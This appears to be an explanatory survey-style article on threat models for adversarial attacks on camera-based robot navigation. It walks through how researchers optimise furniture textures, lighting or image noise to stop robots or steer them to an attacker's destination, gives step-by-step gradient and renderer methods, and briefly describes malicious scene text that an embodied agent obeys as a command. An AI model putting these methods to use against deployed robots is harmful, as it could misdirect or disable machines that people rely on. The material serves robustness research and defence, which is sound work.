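# White-box and black-box threat models for attacks on robot navigation systems

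## Robot navigation, adversarial objects and what an attacker knows

Robot navigation is the task of getting a robot from its current position to a place its user has named. Many recent robots do this mainly by camera. A neural network, a program that learns from examples rather than following hand-written rules, takes in images and outputs decisions about where to go next. Neural networks are known to be vulnerable to patterns that a person would ignore but that can change the network's output completely. These patterns can be on physical objects, such as a sofa, as well as in image files. An adversarial object is a physical or simulated object whose appearance or shape someone has optimised to make a model err. Since at least 2020, researchers have designed such objects to make navigating robots stop early, lose their way or follow a route of the attacker's choosing.

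How much harm an adversarial object does in a study depends a good deal on what the attacker is assumed to know. In a white-box study, the attacker knows the model's structure and weights (the numbers set by training) and can use them to compute how each change to the object would alter the robot's next move. In a black-box study, the attacker cannot see inside the model, but may be able to feed it inputs and record the outputs, or may have only a similar model to practise on. These assumptions are part of the threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, what they can change and what they know.

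### One episode, from image to movement

*Safety of Embodied Navigation* (Wang, Hu and Mu, 2025) lists four navigation tasks: finding an object of a named kind in an unfamiliar building (object-goal navigation), reaching a place shown in a picture, following a written route instruction (vision-and-language navigation, or VLN), and moving around to answer a question. Most attacks in this field concern VLN or object-goal navigation.

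An episode is one attempt at a navigation task. For example, a robot in a hallway might be told to "go past the sofa, turn left into the kitchen and stop by the fridge". *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes an episode as a loop. At time $t$, the camera produces an image $o_t$, which depends on the building, the robot's position and heading $s_t$, and the lighting. The robot's policy, which chooses its actions, takes the instruction and all images so far and outputs an action $a_t$. The action changes the robot's position or heading, giving $s_{t+1}$, and the camera produces the next image from there. The loop ends when the policy outputs STOP or the steps run out. To succeed, the robot must stop by the fridge, so reaching it and driving on counts as a failure.

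Much VLN research models movement more coarsely. *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses Room-to-Room (R2R), a dataset of nearly 22,000 episodes in 90 scanned indoor environments. R2R represents each building as a graph of fixed standing points with links between neighbouring ones, and does not model wheels, motors or collisions. At each point, the robot receives a panorama made of 36 overlapping pictures. The policy then assigns a probability to every neighbouring point and to STOP, and the robot takes the most probable option.

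A single wrong turn changes every later image, so one misread object can spoil a whole route. But a robot can also recover. Li and colleagues give late deviations more weight than early ones when they score an attack, because the robot can often correct an early mistake. A wrong output for one image is therefore weak evidence of a failed episode, and studies of navigation have to run the episode to its end.

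### Where an object's appearance enters the robot

In a modular robot, separate parts do separate jobs. A detector labels the objects in the image, a map stores where they are, and a planner computes a route over the map. The planner never handles pixels, so an object's appearance reaches it only through the detector's labels or scores. LM-Nav, the system that Islam, Salman and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems*, attacked, is a variation on this design for outdoor routes:

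1. A large language model turns the user's command into a list of landmarks.
2. CLIP, a model that places pictures and texts in a common numerical space, scores how well each stored photograph of the area fits each landmark.
3. A search over the graph of photographed places finds the route that collects high scores at a low travel cost.
4. A visual navigation model drives the robot from one place to the next.

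If somebody alters a photograph so that CLIP wrongly scores it highly for "stop sign", the search will send the robot to the photograph's location, even though the search itself is working correctly.

An end-to-end policy has no such divisions. HAMT, the VLN model that Yang and colleagues used, turns each image into numbers with a visual encoder. It combines these with the instruction and an encoded history of earlier images and actions, then outputs the probabilities of the next moves. The object's appearance can shift those probabilities directly, and can also affect later moves through the next few images and the history. The robot ended at the attacker's chosen destination in 4.08% of test episodes when Yang and colleagues optimised the objects for one standing point, and in 19.05% when they optimised them for three successive points.

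Some newer agents leave the whole decision to a general-purpose vision-language model. MapGPT, one of the targets in *AdvNav* (Li and Jiang, 2026), gives the instruction and the views to a model such as GPT-4V, which has not been trained for the navigation task. The model reasons in text before it names a move. The object's appearance still enters through a visual encoder, but an error may show up in a sentence about the room before it causes a wrong turn. Because these agents can also read, an attacker can use text. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who leaves malicious text in the scene, which the model reads correctly but wrongly treats as a command. This failure differs from misperceiving an object such as a sofa, though both may start with a printed surface.

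These designs overlap: LM-Nav, for example, is modular, but most of its modules are large pretrained models. The number of steps between the pixels and the movement matters to an attacker, as does the number of those steps they can inspect.

### Adversarial examples, patches and budgets

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. An adversarial object is the three-dimensional case. The attacker changes something in the room, and the camera captures a different input from each angle. An adversarial patch is a narrower case, in which the attacker fixes an optimised picture to a surface and leaves the rest of the object unchanged.

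Changing the appearance of an object, such as a sofa, requires access to that object and differs from attacking the image itself. In an image attack, Li and Jiang add one noise pattern to every frame from the robot's camera. The pattern is smooth, and they liken it to fog or dust on the lens. To apply it exactly, though, an attacker would need access to the robot's software, as Yang and colleagues point out about pixel attacks in general.

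Attackers usually work under a perturbation budget, a limit on how far they may change a texture or image, often written as epsilon (ε). Yang and colleagues store each colour value as a number between 0 and 1 and set ε at 0.3, so no value may change by more than 0.3. On a scale of 0 to 255 that is about 76 steps, which is plainly visible. The limit is usually written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $\delta$ is the change and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the size of the largest change to any single value. Because the limit applies to each value separately, an attacker may change every value on the surface by the full amount. A larger budget makes the attack stronger but the object easier to notice, and results under different budgets are hard to compare.

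### How studies measure the damage

The basic measure is the success rate (SR), the share of episodes that end close enough to the goal. Yang and colleagues accept any stop within 3 metres of the goal, whereas Wang and colleagues' rule requires the target object to be in view and within 1.5 metres. Navigation error is the straight-line distance from the stopping point to the goal.

Success weighted by path length (SPL) gives less credit for successes reached by detours:

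$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} s_k\,\frac{d_k}{\max(d_k,\,p_k)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of episodes, $s_k$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $d_k$ is the length of the shortest route and $p_k$ is the length of the route the robot took. In an example with four episodes, each has a shortest route of 10 metres. The robot reaches the goal after 10, 20 and 12.5 metres in three of them and fails in the fourth. SR is 3 out of 4, or 75%. The episodes contribute 1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0 to SPL, which is 2.3 ÷ 4, or 0.575. If an adversarial object lengthens the 20-metre trip to 40 metres but the robot still arrives, SR stays at 75% and SPL falls to about 0.51. If the object instead makes the robot fail the 10-metre trip, SR falls to 50% and SPL to 0.325.

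Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect. It needs more care because each study defines that effect for itself. Li and Jiang count an attack as successful if the robot completes the instruction with clean images and fails with altered ones. In the example just given, the object that disrupts the 10-metre trip makes the robot fail one of the three episodes it would otherwise have completed. ASR, calculated over those three episodes, is therefore 33%, although SR drops by 25 points. The gap between the two figures grows as the robot's SR without an attack falls.

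The measured success of an attack also depends on the attacker's goal. Yang and colleagues optimised objects to send the robot along a route the attacker chose. In the test episodes, the robot's success at its own task fell from 82.42% to 53.85%, a loss of 28.57 points. With nothing altered, the robot ended up at the attacker's destination by accident in 3.66% of episodes. The attack raised this share to 21.61%, a gain of 17.95 points. So in a fair number of episodes the robot got lost without going where the attacker wanted. One could quote either the loss or the gain as the success of the attack.

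### Goal, capability and knowledge

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life at which the attack occurs. The three broad goals are to deny others the use of a system, to make it produce wrong outputs, and to extract private information. Adversarial objects are mostly used to cause wrong outputs, though the effect may be to deny others the use of the system. Yang and colleagues also optimised objects solely to make the robot output STOP, and they note that such objects could create no-go zones for robots.

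Capability is what an attacker can access or change. The NIST taxonomy lists six capabilities, including control over the training data, the model's parameters and the inputs to the trained model. An adversarial object requires control over only the part of the input that shows the object. The list also includes query access, the ability to feed inputs to the target model and record its outputs. This is slightly awkward because people mostly discuss query access as a matter of knowledge, since what attackers can learn about the model depends on the queries they can make.

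Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box, grey-box and black-box attacks by what the attacker knows. Their general definition of white-box requires knowledge of the training data as well as the model, so an attacker who has all the weights but none of the training data counts as grey-box. Their chapter on adversarial examples uses a looser definition, full knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters, and navigation researchers follow this one. "Black-box" covers both attackers who can query the model and attackers with no knowledge at all. They divide query attacks into score-based attacks, where the model returns its confidence in each option, and decision-based attacks, where it returns only its final choice.

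The table sets out the resulting levels, with a navigation study for each where one of the four attack studies introduced so far fits.

| What the attacker has | Label | What this allows | Navigation study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's structure, weights and gradients | White-box | Computing how each change to a texture would alter the next action | Yang and colleagues |
| Part of that: the architecture without the weights, say, or one module out of several | Grey-box | Computing effects through the known part only | Islam and colleagues |
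| Queries that return probabilities | Black-box with score-based queries | Seeing a wrong move become more likely before the robot makes it | Li and Jiang |
| Queries that return only actions or movements | Black-box with decision-based queries | Comparing whole routes or single moves | Li and colleagues |
| A surrogate model and no queries | Black-box, transfer attack | Full access to the surrogate, and no feedback from the target | None of the four |

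Two of these placements involve some judgement. Islam and colleagues compute gradients through CLIP, one module of LM-Nav, but not through the language model or the driving model, so "grey-box" describes their position better than "white-box" or "black-box". The placement in the bottom row depends on how strictly "transfer attack" is defined. An attacker can train a surrogate, the model on which they build the attack, by querying the target and imitating its answers, and the NIST taxonomy discusses this under transferability. In the stricter sense of a transfer attack, the attacker never uses the target while building the object.

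### What there is to know besides the model

The levels in the table concern the robot's model. A navigation attacker also has to know, or do without knowing, several other things:

- the building, including where the object stands and from where the robot will see it
- the instruction that the robot is following, or at least its goal
- the path that the robot took before it met the object
- the camera, with its height, lens and colour response
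- any defence that the robot's owner has installed

Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who has HAMT's complete weights and a full 3D model of the building but does not know the robot's instructions or the route it took. Someone who plants an object in a building cannot choose which errand the next robot will be running, so the object has to work across many instructions and routes.

They built the test around that requirement. For each of 273 test episodes in R2R they chose a point on the robot's route where one piece of furniture filled at least 40% of at least one picture in the panorama. They collected at least five other episodes that passed through the same point and excluded any that had reached it by the same path as the test episode. They adjusted the furniture's texture, by gradient optimisation, to work on those other episodes. Then they led the robot along the correct route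 to the chosen point, let it continue by itself and recorded where it stopped. (The results therefore cover only robots that do meet the object. A robot that takes another corridor is outside the test.)

The ignorance has a price, and the figures give a rough idea of it:

| Episodes | SR without the attack | SR with the attack | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used to optimise the object | 91.35% | 46.11% | 45.24 |
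| New to the attacker, familiar to HAMT from its training | 91.33% | 55.46% | 35.87 |
| New to both | 82.42% | 53.85% | 28.57 |

The attack did about nine points worse on instructions and paths that the attacker did not have than on those they did. The remaining difference of about seven points is harder to interpret, because HAMT was also given unfamiliar instructions and started from a lower success rate. Yang and colleagues used the middle group to choose which version of each texture to keep, which probably inflated the attack's result on that group slightly.

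The attacker also knew something about the instructions. R2R supplies three human-written instructions for each route, and the attacker could practise on those for other routes through the same point. The attacker therefore had a good sample of instructions for that building but did not know the one the robot would receive. When Yang and colleagues allowed only one instruction per route, the share of test episodes that ended at the attacker's destination dropped from 19.05% to 12.93%. Someone who had broken into the model but never seen a user's request would be worse off, though both attackers would count as "white-box".

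The lighting attack by Li and colleagues makes nearly the opposite assumptions about what the attacker knows. Their attacker knows nothing about the model's internals and receives only the robot's position and heading after each query. But the attacker knows where the robot is supposed to go, since the score that guides the attack is the robot's distance from the goal, summed over the episode. In one version, the attacker also tries each step twice, with the light on and with it off, and keeps whichever setting turns the robot further from the goal. This requires putting the robot in the same spot twice, which is easy in a simulator.

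Li and Jiang's attacker is similarly well informed about the task. A query returns the probabilities of all valid actions and, at the end, the navigation measures. Computing SPL and navigation error requires knowing the goal. Their score also compares the probability of the correct action at each step with that of the most likely wrong one, which requires knowing the reference route. The attack still counts as "black-box" because Li and Jiang define the term by the absence of gradients.

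Put side by side, the four studies do not form a ladder from much knowledge to little:

| Study | Model | Building | Instruction or goal | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Weights and gradients | Full 3D model | Unknown, with other instructions to practise on | The texture of one object |
| Islam and colleagues | Gradients through CLIP | The graph and all its photographs | The landmarks in the command | Stored photographs |
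| Li and Jiang | Action probabilities | Runs episodes in it | Goal and reference route | Every camera image |
| Li and colleagues | Positions and headings | Runs episodes in it | Location of the goal | The room's lighting |

Such comparisons seldom mention the camera because, in simulation, the same software renders the object for both the attack and the test, so the attacker already knows how the camera will show it. Outside a simulator, the pattern has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light and the limits of the camera, as Vassilev and colleagues note of an attack on object detectors.

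An attacker's knowledge of defences also matters. Islam and colleagues found that their altered photographs were much more sensitive to added random noise than the originals, and they built a detector based on that difference. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for alterations that also pass its check. The NIST taxonomy classifies adaptive attacks, which take known defences into account, as white-box. By that standard, an attacker who has every model weight but doesn't know about the noise check lacks important information.

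### How the surveys sort published attacks

Surveys of this field mostly describe the attacker's knowledge with a single word. Wang and colleagues tabulate representative attacks in 17 rows, marking seven white-box and ten black-box. The table has no column for queries, so a study of 3D objects designed to transfer between models and a study that tunes the settings of a laser spot are both labelled "black-box", and a reader can't tell whether either attacker queried the target. Several rows are not about navigation (one concerns clothing that hides people from detectors), so the counts are a poor guide to how navigation researchers divide their effort.

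The same table has a column for whether the attacker is a user or a third party. The entry for Yang and colleagues is "user", which seems inconsistent with an attack meant to override the user's instruction from outside.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 500 papers on robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world. It sorts attacks first by the layer of the system affected (perception, cognition, planning, action and interaction, or agentic systems) and then, in many cases, into white-box and black-box. For attacks on route planning, the black-box class includes attacks that use queries, surrogate models or adversaries trained by trial and error. The paper also classes the LM-Nav attack by Islam and colleagues as black-box, among attacks on task planners. The label is understandable because the attack never touches the planner, but the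 attack's central step uses CLIP's weights to compute gradients through the model. A reader who took the label at face value would wrongly conclude that an outsider had redirected the robot with access only to inputs and outputs.

Liu and colleagues classify 58 attack records, collected up to August 2026, by the first point at which the attacker makes something in the system untrustworthy, and they treat the technique separately. Malicious text that the robot reads correctly enters through the physical scene, while tampering with pixels or light enters through perception, even if both cause the same wrong turn. They also record the attacker's access in its own field, so readers don't have to infer it from the type of attack. They find attacks concentrated on perception and on the interfaces through which models issue actions, but warn that these counts show what researchers have studied,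 not how likely such attacks are.

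## Why researchers give the attacker full access to the model

White-box tests give the attacker more access than most real attackers are likely to have. The NIST taxonomy calls the assumptions very strong, and *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017), a study of software that detects malicious files, describes it as unlikely that an attacker would learn a trained classifier's parameters. Both still describe white-box tests as useful because they are meant to measure the worst damage any attacker could do. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives much the same reason why white-box access has become the most common assumption in robustness research.

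### The maximum-damage argument

Suppose an attacker may repaint one sofa within a perturbation budget. Let $O$ be the set of all sofas the budget allows, and let $D(o, m)$ be the damage that object $o$ does to model $m$, measured, say, as the fall in the robot's success rate. An attacker who can only query the model, or who has only a surrogate, will at some point settle on a sofa $o_b$. That sofa also lies in $O$, so

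$$\max_{o \in O} D(o, m) \;\ge\; D(o_b, m).$$

The inequality holds however the attacker came by $o_b$, even if by luck. Anyone who knew the maximum would therefore have a ceiling on the damage from every attacker who keeps to the same budget, including attackers with methods that nobody has invented yet. If the ceiling were low, the robot's owner would not need to know who might attack or what they had found out. (A real white-box search may stop short of the maximum, and then its result is only damage that is certainly possible.)

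An attacker who has the weights can run the model on their own computer and query it as often as their hardware allows, so they can use every query attack too. If the gradients turn out to be useless, they can ignore them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) conclude in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a defence that is robust in a white-box evaluation is also robust to black-box attackers, but the reverse does not hold.

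The inequality applies only to attackers who differ solely in knowledge. Li and Jiang's black-box query attack made HAMT fail 49.70% of the R2R instructions that it would otherwise have completed. In the white-box study by Yang and colleagues, HAMT's success rate on R2R fell by about 35% of its original value. The higher black-box figure does not contradict the argument, because Li and Jiang alter every camera image, whereas Yang and colleagues alter one piece of furniture. The two studies also use different buildings.

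Knowledge of the robot's instruction complicates the comparison further. Carlini and colleagues write the worst-case loss of a model $f$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,d(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right],$$

where $x$ is an input, $y$ the correct answer, $x'$ an altered input, $d$ a measure of how different the two inputs are, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker may choose a new alteration for every input. Someone who plants a sofa has to choose one texture and leave it there for whichever robot comes past. If $D_I(o,m)$ is the damage on instruction $I$, then

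$$\max_{o \in O}\, \mathbb{E}_I\big[D_I(o,m)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\max_{o \in O} D_I(o,m)\Big].$$

Suppose users give two instructions equally often, and one sofa texture makes the robot fail only on the first while another makes it fail only on the second. A sofa that keeps either texture causes failure in half the episodes, but an attacker who knew each instruction in advance and could swap the sofa would cause failure in all of them. Yang and colleagues' result is for the first kind of attack, with a fixed object. Li and Jiang search afresh for each instruction, so their result is for the second kind. Even a perfect white-box search that did not know the instruction would therefore not set an upper limit on the success of a query attacker who did.

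The worst case also matters to people who don't expect an attack. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, so in practice the system looks the same as one that never fails. A deliberate search for failures can tell the two apart. If a well-informed adversary fails to make the system misbehave, that is strong evidence that it won't misbehave by chance.

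For defences, white-box testing has an additional justification. The NIST taxonomy notes a history of researchers publishing defences that they had tested against weak attackers, only for stronger attacks to break them. Carlini and colleagues recommend Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography under which a designer assumes that the attacker knows how the system works and relies at most on a small secret that is easy to replace, such as a key. (Whether a robot's owner could keep a model's weights secret is a separate question.)

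Some evidence also suggests that attackers with less information can exploit white-box weaknesses. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, say that in their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box attacks too. Their experience is with defences for image classifiers, which make one decision per image, so it is only suggestive for a robot that makes a sequence of decisions.

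### What gradients save

The formal argument is of little use unless someone can search $O$. A modest texture of 256 by 256 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 196,608 numbers to adjust. Without gradients, an attacker could nudge each number in turn and see whether the robot did worse, which would take 196,608 runs of the model for a single small improvement. With gradients, the attacker can find out how every number affects the loss from one forward run and one backward pass.

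Query attackers have better methods than nudging each number, but they still need many queries. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks with and without gradients on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written command directly into the movements of a robot arm. The attacker places a printed picture in the camera's view. Without gradients, the attacker tries 2,048 variations of the picture, records the arm's predicted actions for each and uses the results to work out how to improve the picture. Repeating this 100 times takes 204,800 queries per picture.

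The table shows the share of simulated tasks that the model OpenVLA failed. TMA is an older method, and DURA is Han and colleagues' own.

| Method | With gradients | With queries only |
|---|---|---|
| TMA | 99.8% | 42.3% |
| DURA | 100.0% | 86.0% |

OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the tasks with no picture in view and 39.5% with an ordinary, unoptimised one, so the query version of TMA was hardly better than a harmless picture. A researcher who had run only the query version might have concluded that OpenVLA was nearly immune to adversarial patches, when in fact the attacker had failed to find a good one. The main practical reason for white-box testing is that it rules out the attacker's ignorance of the model as an explanation for a weak attack, although a poor search or too tight a budget could still explain it.

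DURA narrows the gap by searching only among pictures that an image generator would plausibly produce, a much smaller space. Against a second model, π0-FAST, it caused failure in every task with or without gradients. Gradients are therefore not always necessary for a strong attack, but they make the result depend less on how well the search is designed.

### From the robot's decision back to the texture

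To design a planted object, the attacker needs to know how changing the object's colours would change the robot's decision. This means calculating how the colours affect the image and how the image affects the decision. Anyone who has the model's weights can do the second calculation by computing gradients through the model. For the first, an ordinary simulator isn't enough because it only outputs the finished image. A differentiable renderer is software that draws a 3D scene and also calculates how each pixel would change if a texture changed.

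Yang and colleagues use one called PyTorch3D. The situations they have in mind are a delivery robot that someone diverts to another place and a surveillance drone that someone makes end its rounds early. For each attack they choose a piece of furniture, a standing point near it and a destination at least three metres from the robot's real goal. The attacker's route is the shortest path from the standing point to that destination. The optimisation then goes as follows:

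1. The renderer draws the panorama at the standing point and at the next two points on the attacker's route. To save memory, it draws only those of the 36 pictures that contain the object.
2. HAMT receives the instruction, the history of its route and the rendered views, and outputs a probability for every possible move.
3. The program computes a loss, which is high when HAMT gives low probabilities to the moves on the attacker's route.
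4. It passes the gradients of the loss back through HAMT and the renderer to the texture. A mask discards the gradients for everything except the chosen object.
5. An optimiser changes the object's colours slightly to lower the loss, and the program clips any value that has gone beyond the budget.
6. The program repeats these steps with other instructions and other routes through the same point.

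HAMT's weights stay fixed throughout. The loss for one practice episode, with some of the notation simplified, is

$$\ell(T) = -\sum_{t=0}^{L+1} \ln \pi_\theta\big(\hat v_t \mid I,\ \tau,\ \hat v_{<t},\ x(T)\big).$$

Here $T$ is the texture, $\pi_\theta$ is HAMT with weights $\theta$, $I$ is the instruction and $\tau$ is the route the robot took to reach the object. The points on the attacker's route are $\hat v_0$ to $\hat v_L$, and $\hat v_{L+1}$ is the STOP action. The part of that route already covered is $\hat v_{<t}$, and $x(T)$ is the series of images so far, some of which show the object. At each decision, the program takes the negative logarithm of the probability that HAMT gives to the attacker's preferred move, then adds up the results.

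Suppose the attacker wants the robot to make two moves and then stop, and HAMT assigns these actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or about 1.02. If the first probability were 0.1 instead, the loss would be about 2.63. One unlikely move makes the loss high, which is appropriate because the robot leaves the attacker's route if it misses even one move. If the attack only has to stop the robot, the route is empty and the sum has a single term, for STOP.

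The loss is a stand-in for what the attacker wants. The success rate is no use for computing gradients, because a tiny change of colour nearly always leaves the number of successful episodes the same. But a lower loss doesn't always make the attack more successful. HAMT always takes its most probable option, so raising the probability of the attacker's move from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the loss but doesn't change the robot's move if another option is still at 0.6. Every term in the loss also assumes that the robot has followed the attacker's route up to that point, but in the test nobody puts the robot back on that route after a wrong turn.

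Gradients reach the texture by the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial T} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial T}.$$

Computing the first factor requires HAMT's weights, and computing the second requires the renderer and a 3D model of the building. An attacker without the weights would know how to change the picture but not which changes mislead the robot. Without the renderer and the building model, the attacker could work out a damaging picture that no repainting of the sofa would produce.

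With the usual budget of 0.3, a colour value that started at 0.2 could range from −0.1 to 0.5. Colour values can't be negative, so the program clips the value to between 0 and 0.5.

On R2R, Yang and colleagues run the loop for 300 batches of 16 episodes and save a version of the texture every 30 batches. They keep the version that draws the robot closest to the attacker's route on a held-out fifth of the practice episodes. They measure closeness with normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW), which compares two whole paths and reaches 100 when they match exactly.

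Many robot simulators cannot compute gradients for an object's appearance. In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) attack robot arms in one of these, the physics simulator MuJoCo. They draw the object in a separate differentiable renderer and paste it into MuJoCo's picture of the room. Each optimisation step takes about 7.2 seconds, compared with 24.8 seconds when the differentiable renderer draws the whole scene.

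However, the two pieces of software have to agree closely. When Chen and colleagues matched both camera geometry and lighting, the optimised textures made OpenVLA fail 88.1% of tasks. The failure rate fell to 76.8% without matched lighting and to 65.8% without matched geometry. An attacker who knows the model perfectly but represents the scene inaccurately therefore loses a good part of the advantage. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by using the same renderer for the attack and the test.

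### Why the comparison starts from a rendered scene

That choice creates another difficulty because HAMT normally sees photographs, while Yang and colleagues' renderer works from scans of buildings. They simplified the scans' geometry and reduced their textures to save computation, and thin or reflective objects come out especially badly. On one standard set of R2R episodes, HAMT's success rate fell from 75.61% with photographs to 69.64% with rendered images of the same rooms, without any attack. On RxR, a larger dataset that uses the same buildings and has instructions in several languages, it fell from 59.37% to 53.00%.

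Anyone who compared attacked, rendered rooms with photographs would therefore blame the attack for about six points of damage caused by the rendering software. Yang and colleagues avoid this by comparing rendered rooms with rendered rooms. Their 82.42% success rate without an attack is higher than 69.64% because it covers only the episodes they selected for attack, and probably also because the robot is led correctly as far as the object.

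A rendered baseline still leaves one alternative explanation, which is that any strange-looking sofa might confuse the robot. Dai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *UniTexture*, test for this with robot arms. They compare four conditions: the simulator's own images, the object redrawn with its original texture, the object redrawn with random noise on it, and the object with an optimised texture. These are the success rates for one group of tasks with an altered bowl, over 100 episodes per condition:

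| Model | Simulator's images | Redrawn, original texture | Redrawn, random noise | Redrawn, optimised texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 84% | 77% | 53% | 25% |
| π0.5 | 99% | 99% | 98% | 40% |

Of the 59 points OpenVLA lost, 7 came from redrawing the bowl, another 24 from an arbitrary odd texture, and the remaining 28 from the optimisation. For π0.5, nearly the whole loss came from the optimisation, so the optimisation's share depends heavily on the model.

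Yang and colleagues report no random-texture test on HAMT, so some of the drop in HAMT's success rate could come simply from the furniture looking odd. This doubt applies less to their results for the attacker's own goals, because there is no obvious reason a random pattern would send the robot to one particular place.

### What the objects did to HAMT

The main experiment comprises 273 attacks on R2R and 254 on RxR. The *Supplementary Material of Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks* reports that the R2R attacks involve 68 different objects in 39 buildings. The RxR attacks involve only 20 objects in 9 buildings, because Yang and colleagues took a sample to save computing time. The RxR percentages are therefore less certain than the R2R percentages, even though the number of attacks is similar. Each attack had only about six training episodes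 on average in either dataset, plus one or two for choosing the best version.

The test instructions and routes were new to HAMT, but it had trained in the same buildings. The table gives the results for the test episodes, which all took place in rendered scenes.

| Outcome | R2R, unattacked | R2R, attacked | RxR, unattacked | RxR, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at once by the object | 0.98% | 75.98% | 14.17% | 25.20% |
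| Ends at the attacker's destination | 3.66% | 21.61% | 5.51% | 20.47% |
| Reaches the attacker's destination at any time | 11.36% | 38.46% | 35.43% | 78.74% |
| Completes the real instruction | 82.42% | 53.85% | 59.06% | 25.59% |

The first row comes from objects that Yang and colleagues optimised only to stop the robot, and the others from objects meant to lead it along a route. For the first row, they left out episodes that should have ended beside the object anyway.

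On the R2R benchmark, making the robot stop was far easier than steering it. The object has to influence only one decision to stop the robot, and the robot makes that decision where the object fills much of its view. Steering requires influencing several decisions in a row, and the object may be out of sight by the later ones.

The attacker's destination may be as little as three metres from the real goal, and stopping within three metres of either counts as arrival. A robot that stops between the two can therefore count as a success for both the user and the attacker. This also affects the arrival figures measured without an attack, so the increase caused by the attack is more informative than the attacked figure alone.

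The stop attack raised the rate by only 11 points on RxR, compared with 75 on R2R. Yang and colleagues attribute this to RxR's longer routes, which take about 10.5 steps on average, compared with about 6.1 in R2R. The attack requires the robot to stop after four to six steps, which is normal in R2R but very early in RxR. HAMT has learned typical route lengths from its training, and the texture has to overcome that learned tendency.

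Two other results support this explanation. Even in the episodes used to optimise the objects, attacked robots stopped only 46.05% of the time on RxR, compared with 98.28% on R2R. In most cases on RxR, the search found no texture that stopped the robot even on the instructions used for optimisation. The steering attacks show that the objects could still change the robot's direction on RxR. Attacked robots passed through or ended at the attacker's destination in 78.74% of test episodes but ended there in only 20.47%, so in most episodes they reached the destination and kept going.

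Without any attack, HAMT wrongly stopped beside the object in 14.17% of RxR episodes and in under 1% of R2R episodes. The RxR figure fits less well with the route-length explanation, because a model with a strong learned bias toward long routes should rarely stop early by itself. Yang and colleagues also suggest that HAMT may have learned to follow instructions more faithfully from RxR's more varied instructions and paths. RxR's instructions are also longer, averaging 78 words to R2R's 29. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of route length.

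The robot's success at its real task fell by 33.47 points on RxR, compared with 28.57 on R2R, so RxR was not safer for the user even though the attacker had less control over where the robot stopped.

### What made the attack stronger

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Yang and colleagues varied one setting at a time on 147 of the R2R attacks. The table gives the share of test episodes that ended at the attacker's destination. The standard setting, marked with an asterisk, gives 19.05% on this subset.

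| Setting | Values tried | Ended at the attacker's destination |
|---|---|---|
| Standing points rendered during optimisation | 1 / 2 / 3* | 4.08% / 12.25% / 19.05% |
| Budget ε | 0.1 / 0.3* / 0.5 | 16.33% / 19.05% / 22.45% |
| Instructions used per route | 1 / 2 / 3* | 12.93% / 17.69% / 19.05% |
| Optimisation batches | 300* / 600 / 900 | 19.05% / 26.53% / 26.53% |

When the optimisation rendered the object from only one position, the attack did about as well as chance. Yang and colleagues argue that rendering it from several positions makes the optimisation more like the test, in which the robot sees the object from successive positions.

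Raising the budget, ε, from 0.1 to 0.5 lets each colour change five times as far, but it added only about six percentage points to the success rate, or nine more successful attacks out of 147. Five of those nine came from the move from 0.3 to 0.5, a difference that could easily be chance. A larger budget can never lower the maximum damage, because every texture allowed at 0.1 is also allowed at 0.5. Chen and colleagues also saw failure rates rise with the budget when they tried limits from 16 to 64 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Yang and colleagues' standard limit is higher than any of these limits.

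Doubling the batches from 300 to 600 added 7.5 points without changing the budget or what the attacker knew. The main R2R results come from 300 batches, so they probably understate what the same attacker could have done with about 40 more minutes of computing. At 900 batches, the arrival rate stayed at 26.53%, while nDTW rose slightly, from 50.26 to 51.71.

Yang and colleagues also examined which features of the object and its surroundings went with stronger attacks, as measured by nDTW to the attacker's route. Larger objects went with stronger attacks. Each additional percentage point of the picture that the object filled at the standing point went with 0.59 points more nDTW, so an object that filled 40% of that picture would be expected to score about 12 points higher than one that filled 20%. When they averaged the object's size over the views along the attacker's route, the increase was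 1.50 points per percentage point. No object in this analysis filled more than 47% of a picture, so the relationship may not continue beyond that.

Sofas and tables were particularly effective, which Yang and colleagues attribute at least partly to their size. There was weaker evidence that attacks improved when the practice episodes approached the object from more varied directions. Mentioning the object in the instruction, as in "go past the sofa", made no significant difference.

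### Computing cost, real rooms and a black-box version

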